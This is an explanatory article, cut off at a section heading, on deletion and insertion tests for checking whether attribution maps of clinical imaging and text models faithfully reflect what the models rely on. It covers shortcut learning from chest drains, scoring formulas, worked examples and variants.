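# Deletion and insertion tests for explanations of clinical AI models

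## What a deletion or insertion test asks of an explanation

Deletion and insertion tests check explanations of machine-learning models. Many clinical models come with software that marks which parts of a scan, a patient record or a written note mattered to a prediction. In a deletion test, the tester removes the marked parts a few at a time and records how the model's output changes. In an insertion test, the tester starts from an emptied input and puts the marked parts back.

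Suppose a classifier reports a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on a chest X-ray, and the screen shows the X-ray with one region highlighted in red. A doctor in a hurry will probably take that region to be the reason for the report, and a deletion or insertion test is meant to check whether it is.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two fairly typical classifiers. Each one turns a radiograph into 14 values between 0 and 1, one per finding, which people read as probabilities. A finding is flagged when its value passes a threshold that the researchers set on separate data. Across the two models and three test sites, between 47% and 66% of the flags were false positives. A value such as 0.9 also doesn't show which part of the radiograph produced it.

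An attribution map gives each input feature (a pixel, an image patch, a lab value, a word) a number meant to measure its importance to one prediction. For images, people also call it a saliency map or a heatmap.

### Where the numbers come from

Gradient methods start from how fast the model's output changes when a single pixel changes slightly. The best known is Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). It adds up these gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one. The attributions then sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images.

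Class activation maps come from deeper inside the network. The most common version, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), uses the last convolutional layer, which still retains information about where things are in the image. It weights each of the layer's channels by the average gradient for the chosen class, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse. For one of the chest X-ray models above, it is a 10 by 10 grid stretched over a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph.

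Occlusion is the most literal approach. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across an image and recording the classifier's output at each position. A drop in the probability means the covered region mattered. LIME and SHAP, two popular related methods, hide or alter many combinations of features and estimate each feature's share of the effect.

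Transformers, the newer type of network, cut an image into patches and compute attention weights, which govern how much each patch's representation draws on the others. Plotting these weights gives a map with little extra computation, but the map is not reliable. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention in a small language model with the effect of blanking out one word at a time. The rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for attention rollout, their method of combining the weights across all layers.

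Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, since each must define what it means for a feature to be absent or choose what to compare the input with. A different method might therefore have given a hospital a different heatmap for the same prediction, so the hospital needs a way to check the one it has.

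### Faithful, plausible, useful

People mean at least three things when they call such a map good. Faithfulness is how accurately the map reflects what the model's output depends on; many papers call this "fidelity". Plausibility is how well the map matches what a clinician would consider relevant evidence. Usefulness is whether people make better decisions with the map than without it. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but not faithfulness, which depends on the model, or usefulness, which requires comparing decisions made with and without the map.

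Chest drains show how much an explanation's faithfulness can differ from its plausibility. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to let out the air of a pneumothorax, so on an X-ray it is a sign of treatment. In the archives that supply training data, it also predicts the label very well. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an existing chest X-ray model and found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in its test set. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore did worse on the cases that are more important to detect, because an untreated pneumothorax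 can kill, while a drained one is usually harmless.

This is usually called shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A model can rely almost entirely on a shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on data in which three quarters of the pneumothorax images contained a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images with both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither, but 0.23 on images with only one of the two. In the second group, the classifier usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. The test set was small, but large enough to detect a difference of this size.

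Now suppose the heatmap for such a classifier lights up the drain. The map is faithful, because the output really does depend on the drain. It is also clinically damning, because it exposes a detector of patients whom someone has already treated. The fault lies in the model, and a prettier map would only have hidden it. Developers can act on this kind of information. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, report a project in which a clinician named drains as a likely shortcut and an AI coding agent developed a pneumothorax model that relied on them less. The share of false positives that fell on images with drains went from 40% to 19%, against the 16% one would expect if drains played no part. (The suspicion came from the clinician's knowledge of how wards work. Oakden-Rayner's group likewise found their problem by having a radiologist go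 through the model's mistakes.)

The reverse case is harder to catch. A map can highlight the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look for a pneumothorax, while the model's output hardly depends on that region. This could happen because the sign of a pneumothorax is a thin line and some attribution methods respond to lines and edges whatever the model has learned, so their maps would look right for this disease more or less by coincidence. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) recounts an experiment in which several widely used methods gave similar heatmaps even after the researchers had scrambled the model's learned parameters.

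Published work sometimes treats a plausible map as a faithful one. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to a chest X-ray model, found that gradient-based maps for pneumothorax settled on the margin of the lung, and concluded from the maps together that the predictions rest on anatomy and not on confounders in the dataset. The position of a heatmap doesn't justify that conclusion. The model also recognises implanted hardware, and its maps mark the hardware when that is the target class, so it had the information needed to use devices as a shortcut.

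A plausible heatmap doesn't show that a prediction is correct either. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. At the hospital where their convolutional network had trained, this measure separated correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance (0.484 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). At two hospitals in Hanoi it scored 0.618, which was better but still below the 0.685 for the model's own confidence. The measure is crude, since most of a chest drain lies inside the chest and a heatmap focused on the drain would score well. But individual cases support the same conclusion. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) inspected eight confident false alarms for pneumothorax from one network, and in all eight the heatmap pattern was visually indistinguishable from the one the network produced for real pneumothorax.

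An explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness and plausibility. A faithful and plausible map may change nothing because the doctor had already seen the lesion, while an unfaithful one might occasionally help by drawing attention to the right part of the image. Clinicians most need explanations to help when a model is systematically biased, but Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm done by such a model.

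### Removing what the map marks

Deletion and insertion tests assess the faithfulness of an explanation. If the features that a map ranks highest matter to the model, removing them should change the output more than removing low-ranked features does.

Suppose the drain-dependent classifier gives a probability of 0.95 for an X-ray that shows both a collapsed lung and a drain. One attribution method produces a map that marks the drain, and another produces a map that marks the edge of the lung. Covering the drain lowers the probability to 0.30, while covering the lung edge lowers it only to 0.93 (these figures are invented). The drain map passes the deletion test and the lung-edge map fails it, although most radiologists would prefer the lung-edge map. In an insertion test, which starts from an emptied image, restoring the drain should bring the probability back early, and restoring the lung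 edge should do little. Repeating either test step by step produces a curve, and the area under it is the deletion score (lower is better) or the insertion score (higher is better).

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports a similar result on real data, from running both tests on a breast MRI classifier. Most of the class-specific maps marked the lesion in malignant cases, so they looked much alike. Their deletion scores, averaged over the three diagnostic classes, ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, compared with 0.512 for removing patches in random order. Two other methods had nearly the same scores but produced noticeably different maps of breasts without a lesion. The study covered one model and 116 test cases, so it shows that maps can look alike and score differently, or the reverse, but not how often this happens.

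Developers like these tests because they need no expert annotation or human subjects, only a trained model, some inputs, a map for each input and a lot of computing. Checking maps against radiologists' markings is much harder to do at scale. In the largest of the test sets that Chapagai and colleagues used, 171 of 21,834 radiographs had a radiologist's box on them. Agreement with a box also measures plausibility, so it would count against a map that faithfully highlighted a drain the model had relied on. Deletion and insertion tests are surprisingly rare in the older literature, given how easy they are to run. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, in which 179 studies included explanations and one used a formal measure of their quality.

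The result of a deletion or insertion test concerns only the model. At most, a good score supports the claim that, for this model, these inputs and this way of removing features, the features the map ranks high affect the output more than those it ranks low. It doesn't establish whether the patient has a pneumothorax, whether the marked features are signs of one, or whether the classifier is any good. Covering a drain in an image shows how the model responds, but gives no information about what a drain does in a chest. The breast MRI classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, yet some of its maps comfortably beat random removal. Poolpol and colleagues rightly see no contradiction in this, because faithfulness is a relation between a map and the model as it stands.

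Even a claim about the model alone needs some care. Sundararajan and colleagues chose a mathematical approach partly because no empirical check they could think of could separate artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. A tester who makes claims only about the model can tolerate faults in the model, because a faithful map of a bad model should still score well. Artefacts are a real threat to those claims. The output may fall because the evidence has gone, or because a radiograph with a blacked-out region is unlike anything the model has processed.

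The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the test. The tester first chooses the target score, which is the model output to track. This is usually the probability of one fixed class, such as the predicted class or the correct one. The tester also chooses the size of each step and how to summarise the curve. Next, the tester defines a feature, which can be anything from a single pixel to a whole lobe of the lung, and chooses what replaces a removed feature, such as black, blur or a normal lab value. Some replacements produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, for which the output may be arbitrary. The tester needs a way to distinguish that effect from lost evidence. One option is a retraining test, in which a new model learns from data that already lack the marked features. The tester also needs controls, most importantly a random ranking, in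 which features are removed or inserted in random order, along with enough cases and suitable statistics to show that a difference is more than noise. Deletion and insertion scores can favour different maps, so the tester should decide which to report before seeing them. Finally, the tester decides how broad a claim to make. A claim about clinical relevance or better decisions requires a study that includes clinicians.

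## Running the test and computing the score

The procedure for one model, one input and one attribution map is short:

1. Run the model on the intact input and choose the class whose output will be the target score, usually the one the model predicts. Keep the class fixed for the rest of the test, even if another class overtakes it.
2. Sort the features by their attribution values, largest first.
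3. Decide what replaces a removed feature and how many features to change at each step.
4. For deletion, start from the intact input and replace the first group of features. Run the model, record the target score, replace the next group, and go on until nothing of the original is left. For insertion, start from the fully emptied input and restore the groups in the same order.
5. Plot the target score against the fraction of features removed or restored, and compute the area under the curve.

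The ranking always comes from the map of the intact input. The tester doesn't recompute the map during the test, although the attribution method might well produce a different one for a half-emptied image.

Suppose the test has $K$ equal steps. Write $d_k$ for the target score after $k$ steps of deletion and $i_k$ for the target score after $k$ steps of insertion, so that $d_0$ belongs to the intact input and $i_0$ to the emptied one. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them:

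$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_{k-1}+d_k}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{insertion score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{i_{k-1}+i_k}{2}$$

This averages all the recorded values, with the first and last counting half. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024) instead defines both scores as the plain average of the values after each step, leaving out the starting value. The two versions differ by the gap between the first and last values divided by $2K$, which is negligible with 200 steps but large with four.

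### Where the tests came from

Both tests descend from pixel flipping. Bach and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), used it to check their own attribution method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Pixels ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and flipping one meant multiplying it by −1. The network's score for the true digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest attributions first, but only slowly when they started with pixels whose attributions were close to zero. Some of the pixels with high attributions were blank, since a 3 is distinguished from an 8 partly by the gaps on its left side, so they chose not to judge their maps against an outline of the digit.

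In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea to photographs. They overwrote squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant square, and averaged the drop from the starting score to get the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A higher AOPC is better because it means the model's score fell further. Apart from small differences in how authors treat the end points, AOPC is the starting score minus the deletion score.

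Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the insertion test and the current names of both tests in *RISE*. They did not rely on human-drawn boxes because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, the same problem as in the chest-drain case. They filled removed regions with a constant value for deletion but began insertion from a blurred image. On a standard photograph classifier, their attribution method, also called RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE builds its maps by masking the image thousands of times and averaging the masks, weighted by the model's output. This is close to what the two tests measure, so its better scores are not very surprising.

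Clinical papers that propose a new model now routinely include deletion and insertion tests. For example, *MaxGRNet* (Santo, Bhoyan and colleagues, 2026) presents an insertion and deletion analysis next to Grad-CAM heatmaps for a classifier of retinal photographs.

### A worked example with four regions

An invented chest X-ray has four regions. Regions A and B each contain an opacity (a pale patch in the lung), and either opacity is enough for the model to report pneumonia. Regions C and D are irrelevant. The model gives a pneumonia probability of 0.9 with both opacities present, 0.7 with one and 0.1 with neither.

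Deleting the regions in the order A, B, C, D produces the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first and last values are given half weight, so the deletion score is (0.45 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.35. A slightly worse map might rank the irrelevant region C above B.

| Order | Target score during deletion | Deletion score | Target score during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
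| A, B, C, D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Random ranking, average | 0.9, 0.8, 0.633, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.633, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.583 |

The middle value for the random ranking, 0.633, is the average over the six possible pairs of regions. Removing A and B leaves 0.1, removing C and D leaves 0.9, and removing any of the other four pairs leaves 0.7. The two random scores are equal because two randomly chosen regions are equally likely to be any pair, whether the tester removes or keeps them.

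The same mistake worsens the second map's score by 0.15 on deletion but only 0.05 on insertion. Removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.2, because B is still there, whereas restoring A alone to an emptied image raises it by 0.6. A feature is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the prediction holds when that feature is the only one present. A and B are each sufficient but not necessary, since the prediction fails only when both are removed. In deletion, the probability collapses when the second opacity is removed, so a map that delays B scores much worse. In insertion, delaying B matters less because restoring A has already produced most of the gain.

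Medical evidence is often redundant in this way. Pneumonia often affects both lungs, a discharge letter may name the diagnosis three times, and two blood tests may track the same failing kidney. Any method that removes one feature at a time will underrate all the copies. If the deletion curve barely moves at first, the top-ranked feature may still be important, because a copy further down the ranking may be keeping the prediction from changing.

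If the model instead requires both opacities and outputs 0.1 when either is missing, removing A lowers the output by 0.8, and restoring A alone does not raise it. With the order A, B, C, D, the deletion score is 0.20 and the insertion score is 0.60. The deletion score is better than before and the insertion score is worse, although no ranking could score better for either model.

The two tests also probe the model on different inputs, because deletion begins close to the real image and insertion begins far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first steps largely determine both scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observed that, for one attribution method, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion.

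### Rescaling between the full and the emptied input

Raw scores also depend on the model's initial confidence. Suppose the first model, the one for which either opacity is enough, is run on a second, fainter X-ray of the same kind. Its output is 0.5 with both opacities, 0.4 with one and 0.1 with neither. The order A, B, C, D now has a deletion score of 0.225 and an insertion score of 0.425. Compared with the first X-ray, the map appears better on the deletion test and much worse on the insertion test, even though its ranking and each region's share of the evidence are the same.

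Rescaling removes this effect. Let $p_{\text{full}}$ be the target score on the intact input and $p_{\text{empty}}$ the target score on the emptied one. Each recorded value $p_k$ becomes

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k - p_{\text{empty}}}{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{empty}}}$$

so that every deletion curve runs from 1 to 0 and every insertion curve from 0 to 1. The same formula works on a finished score. For the first X-ray, the rescaled deletion score is (0.35 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.3125, and for the second it is (0.225 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.3125. The rescaled insertion score is 0.8125 for both. Without this step, an average over patients mixes the quality of the maps with the confidence of the model, and a group of uncertain cases will pull the deletion score down for no good reason.

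The formula becomes unreliable when the two anchors are close together. If the model gives 0.15 for the intact image and 0.12 for the emptied one, a change of 0.03 becomes a full unit on the rescaled curve. This usually happens with negative cases, because a normal X-ray starts with a low probability of pneumonia and contains little evidence of it to delete. A tester has to set a minimum gap in advance and report how many cases fell below it. Some papers use a weaker correction and divide each curve by its own maximum, which sets the top of the curve to 1, but the bottom still depends on the model's output for the emptied image.

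Even careful rescaling doesn't make scores comparable between models. The redundant model and the model that needs both opacities have the same anchors, 0.9 and 0.1, but still differ by 0.15 on each test. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) work through similar small models in *Normalized AOPC*. In one pair, both models add up four weighted features, so the correct attributions are known. Even with perfect maps, the average drop is 0.75 for the model that spreads its weight over several features and 0.90 for the one that relies mainly on a single feature. On real text classifiers, they found that the highest attainable average drop was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset, so a value of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared raw values across models.

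Edin and colleagues rescale the score between the worst and best that any ordering could achieve for that model and input. In the four-region example, deletion scores can range from 0.75 (worst) to 0.35 (best), so the order A, C, B, D, at 0.50, gets 62.5% of the way to the best. Finding these limits is difficult because an exhaustive search tries every ordering, and a note with only twelve words has 479 million of them. Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orderings at each step. It works for texts of a few hundred words, but the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, which rules out using it on individual pixels. A hospital would therefore do better not to compare the heatmaps of two vendors' X-ray models by their raw deletion scores.

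### Variants of the two scores

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Several common measures are small variations on the procedure above.

The simplest shortcut is to stop early. Samek and colleagues overwrote only the first 100 squares, about 15.7% of each image, because they cared about how a map orders the relevant regions, not the background. Yoshikawa and Iwata cite studies that stopped after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Stopping early saves time and avoids the part of the deletion curve where hardly any image is left, but the shortened score is a different quantity from the full one. In the worked example, if the tester stops after two regions and divides the area by the fraction covered, the order A, B, C, D scores 0.60 on deletion instead of 0.35.

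Other testers remove the least important features first. The target score should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. If the replacement is the same, this is the insertion test run backwards. Removing the two lowest-ranked regions leaves the same image as restoring the two highest-ranked ones, so the areas are identical. The variant provides new information only when the tester would otherwise use different replacements for deletion and insertion, as Petsiuk and colleagues did.

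*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to get one number to maximise. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same difference for images, sound and three-dimensional volumes, and calls it "Faithfulness". The difference is convenient for ranking methods, and with a single replacement a random ranking averages zero. In the example, the better map scores 0.40 and the worse one 0.20. However, the model that needs both opacities also gives 0.40 (0.60 − 0.20), so the two separate scores can distinguish redundant evidence from joint evidence but the combined number can't.

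For text, many researchers skip the curve and make a single cut. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of text datasets with human-marked evidence, define two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{without the marked words}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{with only the marked words}}$$

High comprehensiveness means that removing the marked words greatly lowered the model's predicted probability. Sufficiency is confusingly named because it measures a shortfall, so lower is better. If a map marks A and B in the X-ray example, comprehensiveness is 0.8 and sufficiency is 0. If it marks only A, both are 0.2, because the probability falls only slightly whether A is removed or is the only region kept. Reading the two scores together therefore reveals redundancy that either one would miss.

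The result depends on the cutoff. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set it to the average amount of text that human annotators marked. They also report an average over cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which is a coarse version of the full curve.

One of their datasets pairs full reports of randomised clinical trials with the question of whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human-marked evidence, attention weights scored 0.506 and a simple gradient method scored 0.016. But average comprehensiveness was −0.002 for attention and 0.046 for gradients. Attention found the passages that people thought relevant, but removing them made almost no difference to the model's confidence. This is an example of plausibility without faithfulness, though the model was poor (an F1 score, which combines precision and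 recall, of 0.429) and all the effects were small. Sufficiency for the gradient method was −0.138, so the model was more confident with a fraction of the article than with all of it.

Another variant measures information instead of pixels on the horizontal axis, because counting pixels treats a square centimetre of black background as equal to a square centimetre of lung. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) proposed performance information curves, which plot the model's performance against the amount of information in the partly restored image. The test starts from a blurred image, sharpens the regions that the map ranks highest and estimates the information from the compressed file size. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes two versions. The accuracy information curve groups the images by information level and records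 the share that the model classifies correctly. The softmax information curve records the median ratio of the class probability to its value on the original image. In both versions, a map gains little from ranking large, detailed regions highly when a small one would have been enough.

*DEX-AR* (2026) adapts the method to models that give written answers to questions about images. It rescales the information axis to run from the fully obscured image to the original, and measures how well the model predicts the correct answer rather than measuring a class probability.

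### What the area leaves out

All the areas described so far share a limitation: they use the attribution values only to decide the order in which features are removed or restored. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) demonstrate this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by stretching the values of one heatmap of a bird in several ways without changing their order. Some versions highlighted a small spot and others a broad, diffuse area, but all had identical deletion and insertion scores.

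Clinicians look at a map's colours rather than its ranking, so they may read two maps differently even when deletion and insertion scores cannot distinguish them. In the pneumonia example, a map with the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 and a map with the values 0.9, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 both give the order A, B, C, D, and so get the same scores. The first map shows two suspicious regions, while the second shows only one, and a radiologist would reasonably take the second to mean that the opacity in B played no part.

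Gomez and colleagues proposed three measures in reply. Sparsity is the highest value in the map divided by the mean, after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1, so a narrowly focused map scores high. It describes only how the map looks and doesn't involve the model. The other two measures test whether the values are proportionate to the features' effects on the target score. Deletion correlation is the linear correlation between each feature's attribution value and the drop in the score when that feature is removed. Insertion correlation instead uses the rise in the score when the feature is restored. A value of 1 would mean that a region twice as bright always has twice the effect.

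Gomez and colleagues tried the measures on a network that identifies bird species. Across six kinds of map, deletion correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.57, while insertion correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.04, about what random values would give. A likely reason for the low insertion correlations is that the network can't recognise a blurred bird until several patches are restored, so its score jumps well after the brightest patch is back. They don't treat this as a failure of the attribution methods, which nobody had designed to have this property. *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification* (2022) applied the areas and the correlations to a clinical task, identifying the stage of embryos from images.

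Redundant evidence also distorts the correlations. In the X-ray example, A and B are interchangeable, so a fair map gives them equal values, say 1 each, and gives 0 to C and D. During deletion, removing the first opacity lowers the model's output by 0.2, and removing the second lowers it by another 0.6. The correlation is 0.82, and it can reach 1 only if the map wrongly gives B three times the value of A. The correlations are a useful supplement, but a moderate value may reflect the order of removal as much as any fault in the map.

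### Step size, target score and computing cost

Removing more regions per step takes fewer model runs but loses detail. If the tester removes two regions at a time, the orders A, C, B, D and C, A, B, D both have a deletion score of 0.60. If the tester removes one at a time, the scores are 0.50 and 0.55. Scores computed with different step sizes shouldn't be reported in the same table. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* describes a pixel-flipping test on 70 chest X-rays in which the researchers set single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM and whole segments to zero for LIME. This suits the form of each map but makes a direct comparison of the two curves hard to interpret.

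The test also needs a rule for ordering pixels with tied attributions. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so a large part of a radiograph may have the same attribution, and the order within that part then depends on the sorting software. Breaking ties at random, with a recorded seed, is safer than processing tied pixels in order from the top left corner.

The tester must also choose between the probability and the logit, the raw number that the model converts to a probability. Probabilities are easier to read but flatten out near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is too small to see on a plot, although the log-odds drop by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. For a very confident model, the early part of a deletion curve may look flat even though each step removes evidence. Logits make this loss of evidence visible, but they have no fixed range, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average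 unless the tester rescales each curve.

A second drawback of probabilities is that in many classifiers they must add up to 1, so the probability of one class moves when the evidence for another changes. Kapishnikov and colleagues give the example of a photograph with a cat and a dog, in which removing the dog changes the probability of "cat". Similarly, if a classifier chooses between benign and malignant, covering a typical sign of a benign lesion raises the probability of malignancy without any new evidence for it. That change should count if the tester wants to know why the model scored malignant above benign. If the tester wants to know which regions the model treats as signs of malignancy, the logit of the malignant class is the better target. Models that score each finding separately, as chest X-ray models often do, avoid this problem.

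Samek et al. and Petsiuk et al. track the score of the predicted class, which requires no labels and explains what the model did. Bach et al. track the true class. The choice makes no difference when the model is right. On a false alarm for pneumothorax, tracking the predicted class shows what set off the alarm, which is usually what a safety reviewer wants to know. The true class would start from a low score and mostly show what the model overlooked. Either way, the map has to explain the same class that the curve tracks. If a test set mixes right and wrong predictions, the results are easier to interpret when the tester reports the two groups separately.

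A curve with $K$ steps needs $K+1$ model runs per input. Englebert and colleagues used 224 steps of 224 pixels on 2,000 images, so computing both curves for one attribution method on one network takes 900,000 runs. Samek and colleagues repeated each removal sequence ten times because their replacement values were random, and they needed roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to process two configurations. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency at a single cut need only two runs beyond the original prediction.

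Hardware has improved since 2015, but the test can still be slow because medical volumes are large and a proper test has to repeat the whole procedure for its controls. Gomez and colleagues reduce the number of steps by removing image regions at the resolution of the map instead of pixel by pixel. For a 10 by 10 Grad-CAM map stretched over a 320 by 320 radiograph, this takes 100 steps instead of 102,400. Almost no accuracy is lost, because the finer steps would only have followed the smoothing between the map's cells.

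## Choosing the features and what replaces them

Removing a feature usually means replacing its value, because a convolutional network needs a number at every pixel and most risk models need a value in every column. The size of the replaced piece and the choice of replacement can each change which attribution map scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on both tests is highly sensitive to the replacement. The problem is worse with medical data, because a value that seems neutral to a programmer often has clinical meaning.

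### The unit of removal

Besides pixels, patches, lab values and words, the unit can be an anatomical region, a time window in a signal or, in a three-dimensional scan, a voxel (a pixel with depth) or a block of voxels.

The size of the units removed can affect which map scores better. Suppose a lung nodule covers a square of 20 by 20 pixels. A fine-grained map might put its highest values on 100 pixels scattered across the nodule. If the tester removes single pixels, the nodule still shows through the gaps, and a network that pools neighbouring pixels may recognise it almost as well as before. A coarse Grad-CAM map falls off smoothly from a peak, so its first 100 pixels form a solid hole, which probably hides more. The opposite can also happen, because scattered black specks form an unusual texture that may change the network's output more than a hole does. If the tester removes whole patches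 of 20 by 20 pixels, both maps rank the nodule's patch first and get the same score, so the test can't show whether the fine map's extra detail was right.

A sensible rule is to use the same unit for all the maps in a comparison and to make it no finer than the coarsest map can resolve. This is a severe limit for some three-dimensional models. Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, trained a network to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI. The scans had 128 voxels along each edge, but the network's deepest layer had only 4 by 4 by 4 cells. Each cell was therefore 32 voxels wide, about the width of an average tumour. They trained a second network to restore the deep layer's map to full resolution, then tested the restored map by removing voxels. This map had the best deletion score (0.506, against 0.584 for a broad map from the first layer),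 but the broad map had the best insertion score (0.919, against 0.887).

They also ran a single cut that removed the top 10% of voxels. The average tumour filled about 1.8% of the volume, so this cut removed more than five times that much. A map could do well on this test without locating the tumour accurately.

Anatomical regions make results easy to discuss with clinicians, but they differ in size, and removing a large region usually changes a model's output more than removing a small one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, controlled for this by also replacing an equal area elsewhere in the image. Their models estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, from ultrasound clips of 32 frames. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, one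 model's estimate moved twice as much as for the control area, and a second model's estimate moved six times as much. Replacing it only in the two frames where experts had outlined it would have made the first model appear to ignore the ventricle, because the estimate moved by 0.0173 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.0182 for the control area.

The other 30 frames had been supplying the same evidence, so the redundancy problem also occurs across time. Han and Kim removed a region that experts had drawn and didn't follow a map's ranking, but a deletion test on any video or volume has the same problem if it removes patches from one frame or slice at a time, because neighboring frames or slices still contain copies of the evidence.

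### What "absent" means in a medical image

Air appears black on a CT scan, so a black patch in the middle of the liver looks like a pocket of gas, which would be an emergency, rather than missing information. White can mean bone, metal or, in the brain, fresh blood. On a chest X-ray, a pneumothorax appears as a dark area without the fine markings of lung tissue, so a tester who deletes parts of the lung by painting them black may be adding evidence for that diagnosis.

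Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, examine this problem in chest X-rays with pneumothorax, brain MRI and oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet during a swallow. In manometry, the disease can consist of a missing pressure wave, so the recording is low where it should be high. Replacing values with zero then reproduces the disease.

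They distinguish two standards for a reference input. "Basic missingness" requires only that the model's output for the class be close to neutral. "Semantic missingness" also requires the reference to be a plausible medical image and to be close to the patient's own. A black image may meet the basic standard but fails both added requirements. A picture of the same patient without the disease would meet all three requirements.

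Geiger and colleagues used generated healthy images as the reference for Integrated Gradients. That method multiplies each pixel's gradient term by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so a pixel equal to the reference gets an attribution of zero, whatever the model does with it. With a black reference, a dark finding disappears from the map. With the generated images, the share of attribution outside the area that experts had marked, which is a measure of plausibility, fell from 0.85 to 0.72 on manometry, from 0.92 to 0.85 on chest X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 on brain MRI.

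A deletion test has the same problem, since replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. If the map's reference and the test's replacement are both black, the map gives the dark finding no importance and the test appears to confirm this. A tester can only catch the omission by using a different replacement.

Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion-style tests, filling the removed pixels with the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, or the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images. The results changed with the fill, and they found no clear criterion for choosing one. They also tested a map with everything outside the experts' marking erased. It didn't reliably score among the best, and they decided not to use such tests to measure medically meaningful attribution. That decision is fair for their purpose, but it doesn't count much against deletion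 as a test of faithfulness, because the classifier may well have used something outside the marked area.

### Replacements for images

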